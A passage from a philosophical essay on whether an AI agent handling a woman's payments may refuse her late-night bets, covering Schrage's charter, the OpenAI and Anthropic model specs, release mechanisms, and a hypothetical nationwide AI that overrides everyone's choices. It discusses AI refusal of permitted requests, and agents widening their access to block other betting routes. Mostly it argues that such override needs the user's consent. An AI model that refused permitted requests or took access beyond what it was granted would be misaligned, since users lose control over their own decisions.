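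The objection applies to the party host's model. Kleinberg and colleagues admit that one could describe the user as having two inconsistent sets of preferences, but they choose to treat system 2's as her "actual" ones. This assumption is reasonable for someone who has eaten more chips than she meant to, but less so for someone like Huckleberry Finn, who reasoned carefully and concluded that he should hand over his friend. An enforcer cannot cite the model as evidence that the forward-looking self is the real one, because the model assumes this.

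In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) raise a similar objection to attempts to refine preferences. Some theorists would correct preferences for bias and missing information, some would discard choices made under conditions such as addiction, and others would consult people's preferences about their preferences. Edelman and colleagues reply that each method depends on an outside judgment. Someone has to decide how much information is enough, which conditions disqualify a choice, and which questions to ask. The possible comparisons are endless, and the questions that would reveal a commitment to honesty are obvious only to someone who already knows what honesty involves.

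The woman may still have higher-order desires. If she has told the agent the same thing in many moods and for the same reasons, it would be unreasonable to deny that there is a fact about what she wants. The objection is stronger when her answers vary, because an agent that picks one of them and calls it her real wish is making a choice of its own.

### How often the agent would be wrong

An agent that knows what a person wanted last month still has to work out whether she wants it now. Its errors depend on its accuracy and on how many people have changed their minds.

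In an invented example, an agent receives 1,000 requests that contradict a wish the user expressed earlier. In 300 of them the user has changed her mind, and the other 700 are lapses. The agent identifies each kind correctly 90% of the time and blocks every request it classifies as a lapse. It therefore blocks 630 lapses and 30 requests that reflect a change of mind, so 4.5% of its 660 blocks are wrong.

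Suppose instead that 800 of the requests reflect a change of mind and the agent is as accurate as before. It blocks 180 of the 200 lapses and 80 of the changes of mind. The agent could truthfully tell users that it was "90% accurate" in both cases, but in the second, 80 of its 260 refusals, or 31%, would go against what the person now wants.

The second case may be more common than it sounds, because people who have changed their minds about gambling are likely to ask more often. Suppose a hundred users once said they wished to stop. Eighty still wish to, but each lapses and asks to bet five times a month. The other twenty are now content to gamble, and each asks twenty times a month. Those twenty make half of the 800 requests. Their share would also tend to grow as the recorded wishes got older.

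These errors may fall repeatedly on the same people. If a woman who has changed her mind still bets late at night, types quickly and gives few reasons, she may look like someone having a lapse every time she asks. She could then be among the wrongly refused 10% every night, while other users never are.

It would be hard to establish the 90% figure, because the agent would have to identify which requests were lapses, and the only evidence for that is more of the user's behaviour and answers. A user's thanks the next morning would suggest that the agent had been right to refuse, but Schelling's doubts about Ahab apply to those thanks too. A user who was angry about a refusal might also stop using the agent, leaving its records mostly with users who had been grateful.

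### Evidence the agent helped to produce

So far the agent has been observing wishes that the woman formed without it. But an assistant that manages someone's money and messages for years will also influence that person's wishes. It may show the woman a monthly total of her losses, mention that a friend has given up gambling, or ask every Sunday whether she is happy with her week. After six months, she might sincerely tell it that she wants to stop wanting to bet. This would not independently confirm what the agent inferred at the start, because the agent's own influence partly produced her wish.

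Kanwal and Tran argue that some influence on people's preferences is unavoidable. They describe preferences as layered, from passing urges to lasting commitments and values, and place higher-order preferences among the lasting commitments. Each layer changes over time, partly through interaction with people and technology. Asking someone what she wants is part of that interaction, so an agent can't measure a higher-order desire without some risk of altering it. People also tend to value an option more after choosing it, especially if their original preference was weak or uncertain. A woman who half-heartedly tells the agent that she would like to gamble less may believe it more firmly afterwards because she said it.

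The agent's influence could also be harmful. An agent whose maker profits from betting could tell her about her wins, describe her losses as bad luck and suggest that she is too hard on herself. She might grow comfortable with her gambling, and the agent could then report that she no longer wants to stop. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, warns that a system can become very good at satisfying wants that it "helps to induce, intensify, or narrow", and the same could happen with wants about wants. If an agent fostered her shame about gambling and then stopped her from gambling because of it, its own records would make it look as if it were faithfully serving her ideals.

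One response would be to leave people's preferences as they were. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022) models users whose preferences shift in response to a system's recommendations. If the system knows their initial preferences and has enough variety of content, it can choose a mix that keeps those preferences roughly unchanged. The paper also identifies conditions under which the system could infer the initial preferences from people's reactions. This would be valuable to a user who does not want an algorithm to change her tastes, but the woman in version one wants to lose a craving, and an AI that preserved her desires would preserve that craving too. If the AI instead helped her lose it, it would be changing her because of a wish that it might also have influenced.

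A wish can still be evidence of what someone wants to want if an agent influenced it. Someone whose friend asks about her drinking may come to want something different, and be glad of the change. As with a wish that comes from a strict upbringing, it matters whether she would stand by it if she knew how she came to have it. An agent is unusually well placed to tell a user how her wish arose, because it can keep a record of what it showed her and when. It could compare her present answer with what she said before it began to comment on her gambling. Its maker could also withhold such comments from some users, chosen at random with their consent, and see whether they came to express the same wishes.

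Neither check would settle the matter for one person. The comparison between groups could show that comments like the agent's tend to produce a wish to stop, but not whether they produced hers. Her early statements are the least affected by the agent, but she may have changed her mind since then for reasons unrelated to it.

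## What an AI could do to enforce a commitment, and how a person gets out

At half past eleven, an agent that can't tell whether the woman has lapsed or changed her mind could remind her of her order, make her wait, or ask someone she trusts, instead of just paying the bookmaker or refusing. Some of these measures would do her very little harm if the agent has misjudged her, but others could keep her from a decision that is hers to make.

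### From a reminder to a lock

Suppose the tennis match starts at one in the morning, so the woman has an hour and a half left to bet on it.

The mildest thing the agent can do is remind her that she told it to refuse bets after ten, and ask whether she still wants this one. If she says yes, it pays, and she has lost only a few seconds. But by the second week, she may be dismissing the reminder without reading it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's account of how its models should behave, warns that asking people to confirm trivial actions too often can train them to confirm everything automatically.

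The agent could instead ask what has changed since she gave the order, which is harder to answer without thinking. If she ignores the question and the agent places the bet anyway, it has only given her something to consider. If it holds the money until she answers, the burden on her is small, but the agent has moved from assistance to enforcement because she can no longer bet without answering. If it holds the money until she gives an answer it finds convincing, it is also judging her reasons and may not let her bet.

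A delay is also enforcement, because the agent makes her wait even though she objects. After a ten-minute delay she can still bet, perhaps at slightly different odds, but a two-hour delay amounts to a refusal.

The agent could also require a third person, such as the woman's sister, to agree. If her sister is asleep, this has the same effect as refusing. If her sister is awake, the woman has to explain herself to someone whose opinion she cares about and reveal a bet she may have wanted to keep private, so some people would prefer that the agent simply refuse.

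If the woman had a bank card with her, the agent's refusal to help might be milder than involving her sister, because she could place the bet herself in two minutes. But the agent controls all her payments, so its refusal restricts her much more. The order of the measures is therefore only rough, and a designer has to check what she can still do after each one.

Finally, the agent could block her other ways of betting. It could ask her bank to decline payments to bookmakers, delete the betting apps from her phone, and ask her friends not to place bets for her. The earlier measures only slow or withhold the agent's own service, but these stop her from betting elsewhere. Telling the agent to refuse her bets does not authorize it to do this. She would have to agree separately and name the ways of betting she wanted blocked.

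An uncertain agent should choose a milder measure in versions one and three, where she has given no order and her wish justifies at most a reminder or a question. But in version two, she asked for a refusal because she expected to ignore reminders, so if she is having a lapse and the agent only asks whether she is sure, it has let her down.

### Schrage's charter

In *Whose Ally Is 'Your' Agent?*, a working paper from the MIT Sloan School of Management, Schrage proposes an agent that mostly asks questions and keeps records. He starts from Schelling's idea that a person has rival selves. In his example, a chief financial officer (CFO) clears a queue of seventeen recommendations from an AI agent past midnight before an earnings call, then goes to bed. Schrage asks which version of the CFO made those decisions, the one who set the quarter's priorities or the exhausted one who wanted the queue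 empty.

Schrage worries that a perfectly faithful agent will serve the wrong one of a person's selves, because it "allies with whichever self holds the prompt". On this view, an agent that pays the bookmaker at half past eleven has sided with the woman's late-night self against the self that gave the order. Economists who study delegation usually worry instead that an agent will serve its own interests.

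For his purposes, a self exists insofar as it can bind the others, and he doesn't look for a true self to settle the dispute. The midnight self is real because it overrides the morning's commitments. A designer could use this test to identify a person's selves, but not to decide which should win. If the woman bets every night despite her resolutions, her betting self has prevailed more often than any other.

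The authority comes from a charter, a standing instruction that the user writes for the agent. Schrage thinks the charter has authority because the user writes it after reflection and away from immediate temptation, makes it an explicit commitment, and is willing to have it judged by later results. This partly answers Schelling's worry that the wrong self might make the commitment first. A late-night order to place every bet for the next week would fail these conditions. But the conditions also describe a calm person making plans, and the survey respondents who valued their thinking during mania would probably say that Schrage had sided with the calm self after all.

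His sample charter, written for a CFO, lets the agent carry out routine actions under established policy. The agent may not let the CFO's latest instruction automatically override thresholds and criteria set earlier. When the two conflict, it shows the CFO the earlier commitment, the proposed action, the evidence, and what would be lost by proceeding or reconsidering. For important decisions, it must ask what has changed (an assumption, the criterion of success, a constraint or a trade-off) rather than simply ask for confirmation. If nothing has changed, the agent says so plainly. The CFO keeps the right to reverse earlier decisions.

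The woman could answer the four-part question by saying that one of the players is injured, which would change an assumption, or that she has received a bonus and can afford to lose, which would change a constraint. Or she might say that she has thought it over and decided the fun is worth the money, which would change the trade-off. Only the last answer sounds much like a change of mind about gambling, and she could give it during a lapse too. The agent would still learn more from any of these answers than from a "yes".

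Schrage gives an example of the charter at work. A CFO has told an agent to flag any vendor renewal over 5% before accepting it, and at eleven at night tells it to push one through. Schrage says the agent neither complies nor refuses, but logs the conflict and raises it for a decision. The example doesn't specify whether the renewal can go through that night. If the CFO can release it at once by giving a reason, the charter works as a probing reminder. If it has to wait until morning, the charter imposes a delay. The difference would matter a great deal for a match that starts at one. Elsewhere Schrage describes a "commitment ledger" that holds a tempted person to an earlier, clearer decision, which sounds more like a refusal.

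Schrage is more definite about a device he calls Reflective Escrow. The agent would complete a task but withhold the result until the user submitted a revised prompt that changed one of the same four things. It would do this only for consequential conflicts, so most actions would go through without delay. This is a light form of enforcement, since the user has to do some work to get the result she asked for. Schrage wants the revision to be hard to fake, but the woman can easily write a sentence about a player's knee, and the more she wants to bet, the more readily she will write it.

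The agent would also record what the user committed to, what the AI proposed and what happened. It could then calculate "commitment drift", the gap between the user's plan and the outcome, and a "deference rate", the share of the AI's recommendations that the user accepts unchanged. A CFO who revises one recommendation in seventeen defers about 94% of the time. Schrage compares these figures to a heart rate, which a doctor has to interpret. The 94% might come from an expert who rightly trusts a good system or from someone who has stopped paying attention. Similarly, the woman's drift would be high whether she kept lapsing or had given up the plan. Schrage doesn't want the agent to minimize drift, because people also learn by departing from their plans.

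The paper is a proposal and reports no trial. Schrage predicts that over the next decade, people who use agents to avoid deliberating will diverge measurably from people who examine where they depart from their plans. He expects the first group to report rising satisfaction and productivity, but says neither is what matters. A researcher testing the prediction would need other evidence that those people were worse off. Low revision rates would not be enough, since he says they can also reflect well-placed trust.

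He also accepts that constant deliberation could crowd out the unselfconscious activity that makes up much of a good life, and would limit his system to consequential decisions. A single small bet on tennis is not consequential, though three hundred a year might be. The agent would have to treat the bets as a series before there were grounds to question them under the charter.

### Whether any default is neutral

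Schrage claims there is no neutral default. An agent has to do something when a user's instructions conflict, and he thinks a company that decides what the agent does has chosen between the user's selves for her.

Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, disputes Sunstein's similar claim that nudges are inevitable because people always choose within some arrangement of options. He replies that researchers have found it hard to establish large, systematic framing effects, and that many choices would turn out about the same under a wide range of equivalent presentations. He also points out that every old city has a layout, but many developed gradually without a plan, so the fact that cities have layouts doesn't show that urban planning is inevitable.

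Schrage is right that the agent's default affects the result, since whatever it does at half past eleven will favour either her earlier order or her later request. That doesn't mean the agent has sided with one of her selves, any more than a postman who delivers an angry letter has sided with the sender's anger. A rule that the latest instruction wins also doesn't depend on any view of what she ought to want, since it would equally let her cancel at midnight a bet she had ordered at noon. It does favour her latest instruction, whereas a charter favours her earlier one.

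An agent's maker could let each user choose the rule for when her instructions conflict. Koralus discusses an employer deciding whether to enrol staff in a pension plan by default. The employer could enrol them unless they opt out, leave them out unless they opt in, or require each of them to choose before going any further. The agent's maker could likewise ask each user, before the agent handles any payments, whether her latest instruction should always take priority or whether she wants some earlier ones to hold. Answering takes some attention, and Koralus warns that even a forced choice can become a nudge if it is poorly worded.

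If a person hasn't asked an AI to enforce her commitment, following her latest instruction is the better default, even though it is not neutral in its effects. Someone who has never written a charter has not authorized the AI to hold her to an earlier instruction.

### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI's Model Spec of October 27, 2025 ranks OpenAI's own highest rules first, then instructions from developers who build products on its models, then instructions from users. Within a rank, a later message overrides an earlier one that it contradicts. The woman gave both the ten o'clock order and the request for the bet as a user, so the request appears to take precedence. OpenAI also wants the assistant to follow the spirit of instructions, which could favor the order, but the rule about later messages is much more specific.

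The assistant may push back politely if a request seems to go against the user's interests, but it must respect her final decision. It may not act outside the tasks she has agreed to, even for her own good, and OpenAI expressly forbids it to act as an enforcer of morality. So in versions one and three, it could mention the woman's gambling but could not refuse the bet because of it.

But the ranking gives her a way to bind herself. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer sets up a maths tutor that gives hints and never the full solution. If a student tells it to ignore all previous instructions and solve the problem, it should keep giving hints. The woman could use a payments app whose developer had built in the ten o'clock rule. If she could program, she could build the app herself. At night, typing as a user, she couldn't cancel the rule, but at noon she could open the code as the developer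 and delete it. OpenAI's rules seem to allow this, although nothing but the effort would stop her from opening the code at night.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list two later versions of the document, from December 18, 2025 and August 18, 2026. The summaries mainly cover guidance about teenagers, false premises and the limits of what the assistant can do, and mention no change to the rule about later instructions.

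Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, January 21, 2026) relies more on the model's judgment. Anthropic wants its model Claude to consider what a user is asking for now, the deeper goals behind the request, and her long-term wellbeing, while respecting her right to make decisions about her own life. If Claude disagrees with how a user wants something done, it can voice its concerns but should still do it her way. Anthropic warns against paternalism and moralizing, and also against technology that serves people's short-term interests but harms them in the long term.

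Anthropic's test for reliance resembles theories of higher-order desire. Claude may let a person depend on it in ways she would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but if she has said she wants to improve her skills, Claude should take that into account. A person's wish about herself can therefore change how Claude should help her. It might make Claude slower to offer the woman in version one betting tips she hadn't asked for, but it doesn't give Claude permission to refuse her the bet, which is a decision about her own life.

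A person who wants to bind herself needs to know in advance what the agent will do. Anthropic acknowledges that rules are more predictable than judgment, and thinks they make most sense where errors would be serious or where people could exploit the lack of a firm commitment. The woman is likely to try to exploit it at half past eleven, when she will have reason to argue with the agent. An agent that kept reconsidering whether to honour her earlier order would encourage her to keep arguing.

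Both companies say that their models don't always behave as these documents intend.

OpenAI also sets some limits that users have not chosen. According to its release notes, the October 2025 version added a section that discourages the assistant from behavior that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on it. The section has the highest rank, so users cannot switch it off. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* adds emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for future models. These limits cover a lonely man who is content to depend on the assistant as well as one who wishes he depended on it less. OpenAI cannot justify them by saying that the user asked, as the agent in version two can, so it has to argue that they protect people. The limits mainly restrict what the assistant does, though, and leave either man free to spend his time as he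 likes.

### Other ways to place the bet

If her agent refuses to place a bet, the woman can still get around the restriction. She can open another app, use a card the agent doesn't control, ask a friend to place the bet, or install a second AI agent that has no record of her order and will follow her latest instruction.

Leakage also makes the restriction look more successful than it is. If the agent refuses twenty bets in a month and the woman places twelve of them elsewhere, its records show twenty refusals, but she has made only eight fewer bets. She may also be worse off on the other twelve if she placed them with an unlicensed site that offers poor odds and might not pay out. The agent can no longer give her a true total of her losses, which may have been the most useful thing it did for her.

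The agent would need to see her bank statements to find out about the twelve bets. It would need control over her cards, her phone and perhaps her cash to prevent them, since she could withdraw money and give it to a friend to bet for her. Each of these measures also affects things unrelated to betting. A block on cash withdrawals after ten, for example, also stops her from getting cash to pay a taxi driver. If the agent reads her messages to find out whether a friend is betting for her, the friend loses some privacy without having agreed to it.

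An AI needs wide access to hold someone to a commitment, which conflicts with what developers otherwise want from agents. OpenAI recommends giving an agent only the scope and access its task needs, and treats expanding its permissions as a side effect to minimize. These limits make sense when the danger is that the agent will make a mistake or follow a malicious instruction. A person who wants an AI to enforce a commitment effectively has to accept more of that danger.

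Agents could instead share a list. If she registered her order once, every participating agent could check it before paying a bookmaker, much as British gambling operators check the GAMSTOP list, without needing to read her messages or watch her other spending. But the list would record that she has a gambling problem, which a lender or an employer might want to know. Agents outside the scheme would also still pay bookmakers for her.

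It may be worth leaving people some way around a restriction. One that takes half an hour to get around will stop many impulsive bets, and it leaves a way out if the agent has made a mistake. But it releases people according to how hard they try. Someone with a strong craving may try very hard, while someone who has calmly decided that small bets are harmless may not bother. The restriction could then stop only the second person, though it was meant for the first. A good release procedure should let out people who have calmly changed their minds and hold those who are acting on a craving.

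### Designing a release

The woman in version two can cancel her order during the day. This rule is simple and lets her act on a change of mind within hours, but the time of day is not always a reliable sign of her state of mind. If she reads about the match at breakfast and starts to look forward to it, she can cancel the order at noon so that she can bet at night.

A waiting period makes this harder. Suppose half of her remaining cravings pass each hour. One in eight would outlast a three-hour wait, and about one in four thousand a twelve-hour wait. A real change of mind should outlast either, though she would miss any bets she wanted to place in the meantime.

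If the agent makes her wait exactly a day for release, a request made at half past eleven at night takes effect at the same time the next night, when she may be craving a bet again. She could also ask for release every evening as a precaution, so that one request was always about to take effect. The agent could avoid both problems by ending every wait at noon and releasing her only if she confirmed then that she still wanted it. This would stop most lapses, and someone who had changed her mind would only have to send one extra reply.

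An order could also expire. If it lasts thirty days and cannot be cancelled sooner, she can't end it during a lapse, but she also can't end it if she changes her mind. Someone who changes her mind at a random point in the term would wait fifteen days on average. A shorter term would free her sooner, but she would have to renew the order more often, and she might let it expire if renewal came up during a lapse. The agent could reduce this risk by asking her about renewal a few days early, in the morning. Expiry is most valuable to someone who has forgotten the order or no longer remembers why she gave it.

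OpenAI requires that every grant of autonomy to its assistant have a shutdown timer, after which the assistant stops acting until the user confirms a new arrangement. This is a sound precaution against an agent doing too much, but it wouldn't release the woman, because her agent enforces the order by not paying. If the agent stopped when the timer ran out, it would pay nobody, and she couldn't buy groceries or place bets. Such a restriction has to end by giving her back direct control of her money.

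She could name a trusted person who can release her, such as her sister. Her sister might recognize a lapse from her voice, as one Dutch patient's sister recognized an episode that clinicians had missed. She might also recognize a change of mind if the woman had talked about it for weeks. But the role is difficult, as the case of Parfit's Russian, who gave it to his wife, shows. Her sister may keep refusing because she hates gambling and prefers the old plan, or give in to every lapse because she cannot bear arguments. The arrangement can also strain their relationship, since each request makes her sister choose between saying no and feeling responsible for the loss.

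The woman could limit these problems when she sets up the arrangement. She might let her sister end the restriction but not extend it, tell her what counts as a good reason, and keep the right to replace her after a short wait. If her sister could not be reached, the ordinary waiting period would apply, so the woman would not be bound indefinitely because her sister's phone was off.

An outside appeal would go to someone independent of both her family and the agent's maker. It would rarely help with tonight's match, because even a quick decision would probably come after one in the morning. That delay does no harm if she is having a lapse. The appeal is useful mainly when she has changed her mind and the other exits have failed, for instance because the agent keeps treating a settled decision as a lapse or her sister will not listen. It would also act as a check on a company that made money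 from keeping people restricted. The reviewer would need a record of what she ordered, what she later asked for and what the agent did, which a log like Schrage's could provide. She should be able to decide how much of the log the reviewer sees, since it would also cover her worst nights.

How quickly the agent must be able to lift a restriction depends on what the restriction covers. If it stops only bets, a day's wait after a mistake means she misses a bet. If she has also let the agent limit her cards and cash, the same mistake could stop her from paying for a hotel room when she is stranded. The Philippine bank released locked savings early to clients who produced a hospital bill. A broad lock on her money would need an exception that worked within minutes, at night, and without paperwork. She could use that exception to get money for a bet by lying about why she needed it. The agent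 could limit such abuse by paying the hotel directly instead of releasing cash, and by asking her about the payment the next day.

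## How far the justification extends, from one person's instruction to everyone's choices

When a woman has set the terms for her own release from a commitment, an AI that holds her to it refuses her only in the ways she arranged. Many people wish they ate, spent or gambled differently, but few have made such an arrangement. To extend the justification to them, a defender has to say which features of the clear cases matter.

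The clear cases are Ulysses at the mast, the Dutch patient with a self-binding directive and the gambler who registers for a ban. They suggest six conditions for an enforcer that claims to respect the person it overrules:

1. She really gave the instruction.
2. The instruction authorizes enforcement, and not just reminders or advice.
3. It names the choice it restricts and the danger it guards against.
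4. She formed it independently of whoever will enforce it.
5. It ends by itself, or she can end it.
6. Someone other than the enforcer can check what the enforcer does.

If a person has actually given an instruction that authorizes enforcement, refusing her later request carries out her own decision. If the instruction also names the choice and the danger, the enforcer doesn't have to invent the terms and can compare the request with the lapse she had in mind. It matters that the instruction is independent of the enforcer, because an enforcer that can produce its own instructions doesn't need anyone's permission. Even a careful enforcer will sometimes misjudge her, and the way out and the outside check limit the damage when it does.

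An enforcer must meet these six conditions to claim that it respects her, but one that fails them may still do the right thing. For example, an agent may be justified in holding back a woman's house savings until morning without any order from her, but only because the loss would be so large. An enforcer that meets all six conditions still has to work out whether she has lapsed or changed her mind.

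The table applies them to the earlier cases and to a new one. In the new case, a single AI system handles shopping, payments and entertainment for a whole country. In surveys, nearly everyone says they wish to be healthier or wiser, so the system refuses anyone's request for cigarettes, late bets or a fourth hour of video.

| Case | Gave the instruction | Authorized enforcement | Named choice and danger | Formed it independently | Ends or allows release | Outside check |
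|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ulysses | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes; Circe advised him, not the crew | Yes, once the ship has passed the Sirens | None, but the crew had little to decide |
| Dutch self-binding directive | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly; her clinician helps write it | It expires, but is hard to revoke early | A judge and an independent psychiatrist |
| Gambling self-exclusion (GAMSTOP) | Yes | Yes | Choice yes; danger only implied | Yes; bookmakers lose custom by it | On request, after the minimum term | The scheme, not the bookmaker, keeps the list |
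| Betting, version one (stated wish) | No | No | No; she names only a desire | Probably | She has no order to cancel | None |
| Betting, version two (order) | Yes | Yes | Choice yes; danger only implied | Yes, if the rule was her idea | Yes, during the day | None |
| Betting, version three (inferred wish) | No | No | No | No; the agent supplies the wish | She has no order to cancel | None |
| AI overriding a whole population | No | No | No | Doubtful | Only if its makers provide it | Only if its makers or the law provide it |

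### Where each case falls short

Nobody outside Ulysses' crew could check on them, and *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited* (Kis, 2009) helps to explain why this hardly matters. Ulysses gave the men exact orders and they carried them out. He would have surrendered much more if he had let them decide whether and when to untie him. An outside check therefore becomes more important as the enforcer has more to decide. For example, clinicians who have to recognize the start of a manic episode need much more supervision than a bookmaker who looks up a name on a list.

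The Dutch directive falls short on independence, because the clinician who helps write it may later apply it. The outside checks largely make up for this, but not for how hard the directive is to revoke. The gambling ban is also hard to end early, but the gambler chose its length knowing that nobody would shorten it.

In version two, the woman's order fails only the outside check. She could add a reviewer or keep the order so plain that the agent has almost nothing to interpret. "Refuse any bet after ten" is nearly as plain as what Ulysses told his men. If she had said "refuse any bet I'll regret", the agent would have to judge every night which bets she would regret, and a reviewer would be essential.

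In version one, the wish is hers, but the agent would have to supply everything else. She never gave an order that she could cancel, so to end the refusals she would have to lose the wish or persuade the agent that she had lost it. A person can spend her whole life wanting to be rid of a desire, and the agent could keep refusing her for all of that time.

Version three has the same faults, and the agent's own inference is also the only evidence for the wish it enforces. If she denies having that wish, the agent has to choose between her word and its inference.

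The justification doesn't extend to the nationwide system, even for people who sincerely want to be healthier and wiser. Wanting to be healthier doesn't specify which choices to override, since bans on cigarettes, butter, motorcycles or night shifts could all serve that wish. Wanting to be wiser is even vaguer. The system also recommends what people watch and read, so it will have influenced their survey answers. Someone who dislikes her betting agent can switch to another, but people have no alternative to the nationwide system. It would be much less dangerous if its makers let people opt out and the law provided a regulator, but still nobody would have instructed it to override their choices.

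Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Positive Alignment*. They want AI systems to actively support human flourishing, but they worry that such systems could become paternalistic by steering people towards a narrow set of values and calling the result benevolent. They contrast "consented guidance", in which users authorize a system to help them act in line with their higher-order goals, with "technocratic imposition", in which someone else defines or enforces those goals for them. Version two is an unusually strict form of consented guidance, while the nationwide system is an imposition even if it accurately describes what people wish for.

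But they would let communities as well as individual users choose a system's goals. This makes the contrast less clear, because a community can choose a goal that some of its members reject.

### The case for going further

A defender of the nationwide system could object that the six conditions favour people who are good at paperwork. Almost everyone says they want to be healthier, thriftier or wiser, but very few sign anything, as the low enrolment in Dutch directives and American gun waivers shows. Those who don't sign may need help more. Waiting for them to sign is not impartial either, because bookmakers pay people to stir up the urge to bet, and an AI that does whatever its user asks at midnight helps them succeed. The defender could add that doctors misjudge capacity and courts act too late, and that a capable AI that had known someone for years might make fewer mistakes than either.

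People do share wishes, such as the wish to be healthier, but this agreement covers very little. A review of *Against Autonomy*, Sarah Conly's book in defence of paternalism, lists people who knowingly put something else ahead of their health. Some cancer patients refuse chemotherapy because they want to be able to have children. Athletes take dangerous drugs to win, and some pregnant women risk death for a chance of giving birth to a healthy baby. Any of them could truthfully say in a survey that they would like to be healthier, but their view of what is worth giving up for health differs from other people's and from the system's.

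Paperwork doesn't explain all of the low enrolment either. Most of the Philippine smokers turned down a contract that the bank's marketers brought to them in the street, though an offer that put none of their money at risk would surely have attracted more of them. Even if 90% of a country's 50 million adults did want the system to stop them, five million would not, and the majority cannot consent on their behalf.

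The defender is right that doing nothing can make people more likely to act on an impulse. But an AI that can refuse everyone could also ask them whether they want to be refused. More than a billion people already use standalone AI systems each month, according to Laukkonen and colleagues. Each of them could answer a question such as "would you like me to refuse cigarettes for you, and for how long?" in less time than it takes to order a packet. The system could also hide bookmakers' promotions from anyone who asked it to, which would weaken the urge to bet without refusing anyone. Some people would ignore the question, or answer no, and go on to harm themselves. That harm is serious and may justify stopping some of them, but the justification would then be the harm itself, not their higher-order desires.

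The claim about mistakes depends on what counts as one. Suppose that of every hundred people whom doctors override, five would have been better off if the doctors had left them alone, and that an AI would make this mistake only once in a hundred. If doctors now override 10,000 people, the AI would reduce the number of mistakes from 500 to 100. That is a good reason to consult it in those cases, but not to override 100 million other people, a million of whom would then be worse off. This count also treats an override as correct whenever it leaves someone better off. If an override is correct only when the person authorized it, then every override in the new group is a mistake, including the beneficial ones.

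Scale also makes mistakes more widespread and harder to notice. One doctor's error affects her own patients, and a colleague may notice it. If a single system misunderstands why people work night shifts, it will make the same error everywhere at once, and nobody will have a neighbour who was treated differently to compare themselves with.

The argument from accuracy also has no natural stopping point. Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, imagines an AI that is much more intelligent than people and sincerely acts in their interests. He compares the result to a conservatorship, in which a guardian takes over decisions for someone who cannot make them in her own interest. As the AI's decisions improve, people have less and less reason to decide anything themselves, including whom to marry and how to vote. They can insist on choosing and get worse results, or submit. Krook assumes that no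 reward could compensate for the loss of autonomy, which seems too strong, since people reasonably give up some of it for a salary or a mortgage. But he is right that if the better judge should decide, the AI's authority extends to everything it judges better than people do.

### Conly's open defence of coercion

A defender who still wants to stop people from smoking can drop the claim that they asked to be stopped. In *Against Autonomy*, the philosopher Sarah Conly recommends that governments ban cigarettes and trans fats, make restaurants serve smaller portions, increase compulsory savings and limit how much people can borrow. She argues that autonomy is not valuable enough to offset what people lose by choosing badly, and that research in psychology and behavioural economics shows they choose badly in ways they can't correct by trying harder.

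Her example is a man about to drink antifreeze because he thinks it is a sports drink. She would tell him, and if he didn't believe her, she would grab his arm. In her view, many ordinary situations are essentially like this, because people do themselves grave harm through an error in thinking. The comparison is less convincing for smokers, because many of them accept the facts and smoke anyway, while the man would put down the antifreeze if he knew what it was.

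Conly mentions higher-order desires, or something close to them, when she calls it a good bet that most smokers wish they didn't smoke. But she treats this as a sign that education and high prices have failed to get people what they want, not as permission to intervene. She also rejects the usual attempts to limit paternalism to a small area, because competence, knowledge and voluntariness come in degrees and she finds no natural place to draw a line. She would decide each case by comparing an intervention's benefits for people with its drawbacks, including the psychological burden on them.

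Conly says that coercive paternalism does not respect people's ability to choose well, because she thinks that in many cases they have no such ability. She does claim to respect human value, and she accuses her opponents of letting respect become an excuse for inhumanity. Her kind of respect is concern for how people's lives go, so it doesn't commit her to saying that a smoker has secretly agreed to the ban. A smoker who hates the ban can therefore dispute her estimate of its harms and benefits without having to prove what he really wants.

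The review of *Against Autonomy* raises several problems with Conly's position. A ban needs penalties, and fining a motorcyclist for riding without a helmet condemns and harms him because he risked harming himself. Conly would rather pursue the companies that make and import cigarettes, but the reviewer imagines a manufacturer asking why he should go to jail for selling people what they want. The reviewer also objects that she treats liberty as one good among others, to trade off or maximize. One can also honour a value without trying to produce as much of it as possible. Just as defenders of democracy think badly informed people should have the vote, opponents of paternalism think people who are bad at prudent decisions should usually still make their own.

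Medicine is the hardest case for her. Competent patients have the right to refuse treatment even when refusing will clearly damage their health. The reviewer doubts that consequences alone can explain this right, and a rule that weighed harms and benefits in each case would erode it.

An AI company that borrowed Conly's argument would lose one of her main safeguards. She answers the fear of despotism by arguing that all groups of people are prone to poor reasoning, so this weakness entitles none of them to rule the others, and an elected government should make the rules. But the case for letting an AI override people depends on the claim that the AI does not share their weakness. The AI, or whoever controls it, would then have the kind of superiority that Conly says no human group can claim. She also writes about laws, which citizens can debate and repeal, rather than a company's settings.

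### Why a population can't tie itself to the mast

Conly's reliance on elected governments suggests another way to describe such overrides as self-binding. If a country votes for an AI that refuses to sell cigarettes, perhaps its people have instructed the AI to restrain them, as Ulysses instructed his crew.

*Ulysses Unbound* (2000), by the political theorist Jon Elster, quotes Spinoza's remark that kings follow Ulysses' example when they tell their judges to ignore any royal command that breaks established law. Judges who refuse such a command are obeying the king's earlier instruction, as the crew obeyed Ulysses' when they kept him tied to the mast. But Spinoza's king is one person limiting his own power.

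In his earlier book *Ulysses and the Sirens*, Elster described independent central banks and periodic elections as ways for a democracy to bind itself. He later decided that he had taken the idea too seriously. In *Ulises revisitado*, he warns that concepts for studying individuals can mislead when applied to groups as though groups were large individuals. The historian Jens Arup Seip had told him that in politics people never try to bind themselves, only others. Elster thinks this is exaggerated, but closer to the truth than the view that constitutions are mainly acts of self-binding.

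He gives an example from the French Revolution. In 1789 Louis XVI gathered troops around Versailles, where the constituent assembly was meeting. The constitution of 1791 then barred the king from bringing regiments within about 59 kilometres of the legislature unless it requested or authorized them. The assembly used this rule to bind the king, who had no say in it, rather than itself.

Elster's other example is more like a vote on cigarettes. Suppose that 51% of the members of a constitutional assembly favour strong property rights but expect to lose their majority. They write the rights into the constitution and require a two-thirds vote to change them. They have bound the 49% who disagreed and future majorities, but it would be odd to say that the country has bound itself.

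Conly put the smoking rate among American adults at about 20%. Non-smokers could therefore have outvoted all smokers by four to one without giving up anything themselves. Smokers who voted for the ban because they wanted to quit could fairly claim to have tied themselves to the mast, but those who voted against it would be in the position of the French king.

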